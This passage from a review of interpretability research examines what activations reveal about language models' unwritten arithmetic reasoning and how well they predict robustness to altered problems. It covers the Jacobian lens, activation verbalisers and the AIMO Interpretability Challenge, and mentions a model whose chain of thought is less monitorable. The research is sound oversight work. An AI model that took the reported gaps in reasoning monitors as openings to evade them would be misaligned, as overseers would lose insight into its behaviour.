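where W_U is the matrix that converts final activations into token scores and norm rescales the vector. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Nobody trains the lens to find a particular intermediate result, so the objection about flexible maps has less force here than it does against probes and learned alignments.

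One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

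The swap could have worked simply because the ant direction already contained some of the answer, "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate result took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the view that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs.

Opus 4.5 also completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing any steps. Across successive layers, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49. Separate patching experiments confirmed that the model used these values in this order. Opus 4.5 did three operations in a single pass, more than Qwen2.5-7B usually managed before its chain of thought in Kudo and colleagues' test, so their findings may not hold for stronger models given equally short problems.

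Activations can encode a calculation unrelated to the surrounding text. Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the copied sentence gave no sign of the arithmetic.

#### Presence, absence and use

A word's appearance in the lens does not prove that the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

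A model can also have information when no word for it appears in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it must have tracked their length, because it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When someone asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use these lens directions for reports and flexible reasoning, while routine processing can bypass them.

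The lens is limited in what it can show about arithmetic. The researchers tested whether swapping one concept would correctly change the model's answers to several questions about it, and swaps of number words did particularly badly. The model may calculate with small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture. The lens also has directions only for single-token concepts.

Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the strongest setting. On GSM8K, the removal harmed performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' finding that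 models calculate intermediate results as they write.

### Turning activations into sentences

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's chain of thought is less monitorable than those of earlier models, meaning that people can learn less about the model's behaviour by reading it. If the text becomes less informative, a readable account of the activations would be more valuable. The Jacobian lens gives only lists of words, whereas an *activation verbaliser*, a language model that takes an activation as input, describes it in sentences.

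One way to train a verbaliser is to pair it with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description. Together they form a *natural-language autoencoder*. The training rewards descriptions that preserve information, whether or not they are true. An *activation oracle* instead answers questions about activations, such as "What is the model computing?", and needs no training in reconstruction.

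In 2026, researchers tested whether such tools could recover the reasoning behind answers that a model gives without writing any steps. They used about 900 competition mathematics problems and natural-language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They began by measuring how much information the descriptions preserved:

fraction unexplained = error of the rebuilt activation / error from always using the average activation

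Both errors are mean squared errors, so a value above 1 means the autoencoder does worse than ignoring the activation. For Qwen, the value was above 1 across the problems. The researchers also varied the price of a can of soup within a single problem, which changes how many cans a dollar buys. All three autoencoders then scored above 1. Their descriptions are therefore unreliable about the particular numbers in a calculation, although Gemma's reflected some of the differences.

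The descriptions contained hints of reasoning but were rarely coherent. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Just before these correct answers, 84% of the descriptions mentioned the answer the model was about to give, but only 42% singled it out from other candidates. About 16% resembled a chain of thought, compared with only one description among the 78 wrong answers.

The verbaliser may have invented these hints by recovering the problem, guessing the answer and making up plausible reasoning that connects them. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. Reconstructions of the activation from the best of ten fakes were as accurate as those from the real description, although those from a single fake were usually worse. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not by itself show that the verbaliser read its account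 of the reasoning from the activation.

Results from an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B give a stronger reason for caution. When the oracle could read activations from the problem's own tokens, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that led to the correct answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle most likely recovered the problem from the activations and solved it, instead of reporting what Qwen3-8B had done.

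Hiding those activations did not remove the problem. In one question, 128 students had to form teams of at most eight, and Qwen3-8B correctly answered 16. The oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and gave the answer 4. The language models grading the oracle's output gave this account the top mark for coherence, although its answer differed from Qwen3-8B's.

The researchers also tried to confirm a description by intervening. Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. The researchers edited this mistake out of the description, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited version, and steered the model with the difference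 between the two activations. Gemma then answered 6.

This result is weak evidence that the description had identified the cause of the error, because steering with vectors from other problems also corrected the answer 17% of the time. Across 65 candidate errors, the problem's own vector fixed 11, while a vector from a randomly chosen other problem fixed 10. Most of the corrections may therefore have come from disturbing the activation, regardless of what the description said.

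## Predicting from the inside which correct answers are robust

Interventions can show that a model used a subtotal on one problem, and variants can show whether it still answers correctly when the problem is changed. Researchers can combine the two by examining a model's activations on a problem it has solved, predicting whether it will also solve variants, and then testing it on them. If these predictions are more accurate than predictions based on the problem's text and difficulty, the activations contain information about reliability that is hard to get elsewhere.

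*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers need such predictions to choose between explanations. In its machine translation example, one explanation is that the model represents gender directly, and another is that it uses a person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations are reproducible, so researchers have to compare what each predicts for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ systematically from those used to develop the explanations.

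### Testing a variable in a familiar context

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables found on familiar prompts help to predict a model's correctness on altered ones. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks:

- *Prices*: decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds.
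- *Names*: read a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one name, and give the other name.
- *Countries*: name the country that a city is in.
- *MMLU*: answer multiple-choice knowledge questions.
- *Harry Potter*: follow an instruction to act as if the books were unknown, when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

For each task, they took a simple algorithm from earlier research. In the countries task, for example, the model retrieves the country when it processes the city's name and outputs it later. They located the algorithm's variables in the model with distributed alignment search, using interchange interventions on prompts the model had answered correctly.

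Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the variable still works when moved out of an altered prompt. The researchers run the model on the altered prompt and save both its answer and the activations that encode the variable. They insert those activations into k familiar prompts, one at a time, and compute

score = (swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts) / k

Suppose a prompt gives two cities in Suriname as examples and then asks for the country of Lyon. The model answers "France". If inserting its country variable into five prompts about other cities produces "France" four times, the score is 0.8. If the model instead copies the examples and answers "Suriname", the variable may still encode France. In that case, none of the five insertions will produce "Suriname" and the score will be 0.

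The method doesn't need the correct answer to the altered prompt, or any wrong answers to learn from. But it checks whether the answer is consistent with the variable, not whether it is true. If the model encoded Belgium for Lyon and answered "Belgium", the score would be high.

The second method, *value probing*, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the probability it gives the most likely value as the score. If the variable in the names task records whether the repeated name came first or second, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 would suggest that the answer is correct, while 0.55 and 0.45 would make it doubtful.

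Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its output and with ordinary correctness probes. They trained the probes on three kinds of activation: those at the last token of the prompt, those that encode the causal variable, and "background" activations that the algorithm doesn't use. Every test set contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

They altered the prompts in ten ways, which reduced the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. For each task, the table gives the AUROC on familiar prompts, then the AUROC after one of the alterations. For confidence, it shows the best of four settings in each case.

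| Method | Prices (new currency symbol) | Names (Chinese names) | Countries (misleading examples) | MMLU (distracting option) | Harry Potter (reworded prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.682 → 0.739 |
| Probe, background activations | 0.595 → 0.556 | 0.737 → 0.541 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.762 → 0.698 | 0.721 → 0.660 |
| Probe, last prompt token | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.940 → 0.648 |
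| Probe, causal variable | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.895 → 0.917 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.940 → 0.650 |
| Value probing | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.774 → 0.649 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.908 → 0.931 | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Probes at the last prompt token did very well on familiar prompts and often failed on altered ones. The price probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed, which does not affect the correct answer. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and the researchers report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

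Another test on the countries task varied the severity of the change. When the examples in the prompt were cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The AUROC of confidence fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

#### How much of the credit belongs to causal variables

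Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features predict correctness more robustly than other features. Their results support this better for counterfactual simulation than for causal features in general. On MMLU and Harry Potter, where the causal variable is located at the last prompt token, a probe on the variable did little or no better than a probe on that token. On a reworded version of the names task, a probe on background activations scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for one on the causal variable. Counterfactual simulation may do better largely because it tests what the variable does in another context, which a probe never does.

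A variable can also strongly affect answers yet predict correctness poorly. Such variables appeared in early layers, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the pens problem, a model might always encode the 12 and make its mistakes when it subtracts.

None of the comparisons includes a classifier that reads only the prompt. In the prices task, an item that costs a few cents more than the upper bound is probably harder to judge than one that costs twice the bound, and a simple program could measure that distance. The strong results on altered prompts make it unlikely that counterfactual simulation only measures difficulty, but a prompt-only classifier would show how much of its performance comes from difficulty.

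The method also needs a known algorithm and templated prompts, and these tasks are much simpler than competition mathematics. More importantly, the researchers take the activations from the altered prompt, so they can judge an answer to a variant only after running the model on that variant. This is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't predict robustness from the original problem alone.

### Patterns that predict a rule without supporting it

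In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted how models would behave on unfamiliar inputs using only their activations on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or not. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the *counting* rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the *nesting* rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket.

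Both rules accept "(())" and reject "())))". They disagree about "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes a bracket that was never opened. The researchers kept strings like this out of training and used 1,000 of them to find out which rule each model had learned.

All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they fell into separate groups on the new ones. Some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although they couldn't have been using that shortcut alone on familiar strings. A model can therefore be highly accurate on familiar inputs and still rely on a shortcut on unfamiliar ones.

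To predict whether a model would follow the nesting rule on new strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Models that had such a head when tested on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. This association also held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, so it was not due only to one-layer models, which never learned the nesting rule and never had such a head.

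The researchers then removed the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of hierarchical head became worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, as expected if they relied on those heads. Models with a second, more common type became better at it. The second type predicted use of the nesting rule just as well as the first, even though it interfered with applying the rule. Removing the patterns of one head at a time had similar effects.

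They found a similar predictor in 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model must move "does" to the front. In the training data, the word to move was always both the first auxiliary verb and the main clause's auxiliary, so a rule based on either again fitted equally well. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, but removing their attention patterns left its behaviour essentially unchanged.

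These findings conflict with the view of Huang and colleagues that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour, but the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule, so a by-product of learning the rule can be a good predictor if it appears in most models that learn it. Researchers auditing one large model rarely have hundreds of comparable models from which to learn such an association. Huang's team predicts which of one model's answers are correct, and in that case there is clearer reason to expect a causal variable to keep predicting correctness when the prompt changes.

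In the bracket experiment, removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new ones. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation that does nothing on the original problem is therefore weak evidence that the component won't matter on variants of that problem.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

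The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, now under way, applies this idea to much harder problems. NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, accepted it as one of the year's 16 competitions. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate contest between AI systems on olympiad-level problems, supplies problems and models to the challenge.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) defines each item as a triple (X, M, Δ), where X is a problem, M is a model that has answered it correctly, and Δ is a type of change to the problem, known as a distribution shift. An entry has to output 1 if the model's answer is robust to that shift and 0 if it isn't. There are 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, and the organisers plan to include at least eight models. One track has no limit on model size, and another covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters,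 for methods such as SAEs that take a lot of compute to train on large models.

The organisers make variants from symbolic templates, as GSM-Symbolic does for school mathematics. One template has slots for the three sides of a triangle ABC, and a seven-step program computes the answer. The program first finds the length CX, where X is the point where the bisector of angle B meets CA. It ends with the length BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the answer is m + n. If BC is 60, CA is 70 and AB is 24, then CX is 50, BE is 660/71 and the answer is 731. Such programs give intermediate results as well as answers, so researchers could also test whether a model encodes and uses a quantity such as CX.

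The table gives one example of each type of variant the organisers had implemented by May 2026. The percentages are a model's accuracy on an original problem and on its variants.

| Variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | The wording, but not the meaning | GPT-5.2: 100% → 60% |
| Rename | The names of variables or objects | Qwen3.5: 60% → 20% |
| Domain | The setting, with the same mathematics | Qwen3.5: 60% → 10% |
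| Distract | Irrelevant but plausible information is added | Qwen3.5: 60% → 20% |
| Typos | Harmless typing or formatting errors | Gemini-3.1 Pro: 60% → 30% |
| Expert perturbation | An edit that exploits conventions or unstated assumptions, with the same answer | GPT-OSS-120B: 70% → 20% |
| Expert no-solution | The problem becomes unanswerable, for example because a premise is missing | Qwen3-8B: 100% → 10% |

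These examples show that the templates can produce variants on which strong models fail, but not how often that happens. The organisers chose them as illustrations, and the samples may be small. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts each. With so few attempts, neither GPT-5.2's drop nor Qwen3.5's drop on renaming would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test. The no-solution variants also test a different ability, because the model has to notice that the problem has no answer.

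#### What counts as robust

The paper defines a robust answer in two ways. In the text, an answer is robust if the model is correct on *all* variants under the shift. In the formula, an answer is robust unless the model fails on a *majority* of them. If the model fails on four of ten variants, the answer is robust by the second definition but not by the first.

The choice of definition would affect the paper's own examples. If GPT-5.2's 60% means it fails on 40% of the rephrased versions, its answer would be robust under the formula. Qwen3.5 fails on 80% of renamed versions, so its answer would be fragile under either definition. But the organisers also intend to exclude cases where the model doesn't solve the original problem consistently, and Qwen3.5 solved this one only 60% of the time.

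In May 2026, the competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, described the task differently. For each problem, entrants would receive either the highest-ranked model that passed every robustness check or the highest-ranked model that relied on at least one spurious pattern. If the same two models filled these roles on most problems, an entry could score well by recognising which model it had been given.

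A similar shortcut, related to the difficulty confound, may exist in the version with triples. The models in the test set also appear in the validation data, so an entry could learn that one model is usually fragile, or that all models usually fail on no-solution variants. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model and type of variant, which should help reveal such shortcuts. A classifier that uses only the problem's text, the model's name and the type of shift would check for them more directly.

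The rules allow entries to use weights, activations, token probabilities and other statistics. An entry also has an hour per problem on eight GPUs, and the rules published in May don't clearly forbid it from writing its own paraphrases and running the model on them. Whether a high score was a success for interpretability would therefore depend on what the winning method used.

Small differences between entries will be hard to interpret. Eight models and 30 problems give about 240 test items. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 3 percentage points if the items were independent, but it could be as high as 9 if all the items from the same problem tended to be right or wrong together. The organisers plan to calculate confidence intervals by resampling test items, but resampling whole problems would be safer.

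#### The first baselines

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using ten-fold cross-validation on a sample of the data. A probe that read the activation at the last token of the problem was up to 58.37% accurate (±7.5), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought was up to 69.23% accurate (±10.13).

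The confidence classifier used the whole solution, while the probe used an activation from before the model had written anything, so this result does not show that outputs reveal more about robustness than internals do. A fairer comparison would give a probe activations from the same solution. The model computes its token probabilities from its last layer's activations, so those activations must contain at least as much information as the probabilities.

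The weaker result suggests that a simple probe with little training data predicts robustness poorly from this model's state at the end of the problem. This is plausible because a model often chooses its method while it writes. A signal could also exist at another token, or in a form that a simple probe can't extract.

Even the gap between the baselines is uncertain. If the ± figures give the spread over the ten folds, the two ranges overlap considerably, and the organisers don't report a test of the difference. They also tried several classifiers and layers and, as "up to" indicates, reported the best results, which tend to overstate performance.

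Problem difficulty could also explain the confidence classifier's success, and neither baseline controls for it. A model that can barely solve a problem may have low confidence in its answer to the original version and fail when anything in the problem changes.

The organisers plan to publish the final results on 1 December 2026, and none had appeared by early October. The rules described here date from 15 May and may have changed. The published entry deadlines conflict. The paper gives 1 October but also says the competition's main phase runs until 1 November, and the website gave 25 October.

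### A combined study from start to finish

The following study and all its numbers are invented. It tests only whether a model's correct answers to problems like the pens one are more likely to be robust when they depend on an encoded subtotal.

The researchers write 600 short stories in which someone has several groups of items and gives some away. The model must answer immediately, without written steps. The researchers keep the 500 stories it solves in at least nine out of ten attempts, using 200 for development and 300 for the test.

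Each story has 20 variants with new wording and numbers. All the stories use the same 20 sets of numbers, so a story can't seem fragile only because its variants need harder arithmetic. Ten of the variants also contain an irrelevant clause, such as "two of the pens are blue". The researchers don't use these ten during development, so the test includes a type of change that the predictors weren't fitted to. An answer counts as robust if the model solves at least 18 of the 20 variants.

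*Baselines.* Four predictors use only the original story or other models:

- A fine-tuned language model reads the story and predicts whether the answer is robust.
- A difficulty score gives the accuracy of five other models on the same story's variants.
- A confidence score gives the probability that the tested model assigns to its answer.
- A probe reads the tested model's whole activation at the end of the story.

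The researchers use the development stories to look for activations that encode the subtotal, which is the causal variable. They accept a candidate only if at least 80% of interchange interventions on new development stories give exactly the predicted answer. They repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights, and again with an absurd algorithm, to check that both score much lower.

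They then calculate a *use score* for each original test story. For the pens problem, they insert subtotals from 20 other stories, one at a time. If 18 of the 20 swaps give exactly the predicted answer, the use score is 0.9.

The researchers publish their predictions for all 300 stories before running the tested model on any test variants. They also publish the smallest improvement they would consider meaningful, an AUROC gain of 0.03 over the combined baselines.

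*Results.* The model's answers are robust for 180 stories and fragile for 120. The right-hand column of the table compares robust and fragile answers only between stories of similar difficulty, using five bands of the difficulty score.

| Predictor | AUROC, all test stories | AUROC within difficulty bands |
|---|---|---|
| Text reader | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Difficulty score | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Confidence | 0.72 | 0.60 |
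| Probe on the whole activation | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Use score | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Four baselines combined | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Four baselines and use score | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The probe looks better than the use score when judged on all the stories, but within the difficulty bands its AUROC falls to 0.60, while the use score's hardly changes. Adding the use score to the baselines raises the within-band AUROC by 0.11 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.17). Because the whole interval is above 0.03, the result supports the claim for this model and this kind of problem.

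If the gain had been 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.02, the result would have refuted the claim that the use score adds a meaningful amount, even if interchange accuracy had been 95%. The model would be using its subtotal, but knowing this would not help researchers predict which answers are robust. An interval from −0.05 to 0.12 would neither support nor refute the claim, and the researchers would need more stories.

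The explanation for the claim, that answers with low use scores are often recalled, can also be tested. If it is correct, the model should sometimes repeat the original answer after the numbers in these stories change, for example by answering 7 when the shop has 6 boxes. If its errors on the changed stories are instead spread over many values, recall is probably not why the original answers are fragile.

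The researchers can also repeat the swaps on variants that the model solves. If the subtotal no longer affects the answer, the model must be solving those variants another way. The use score would still be a valid predictor, like the attention heads that interfered with the nesting rule, but the claim that using the subtotal makes the answers robust would be wrong.
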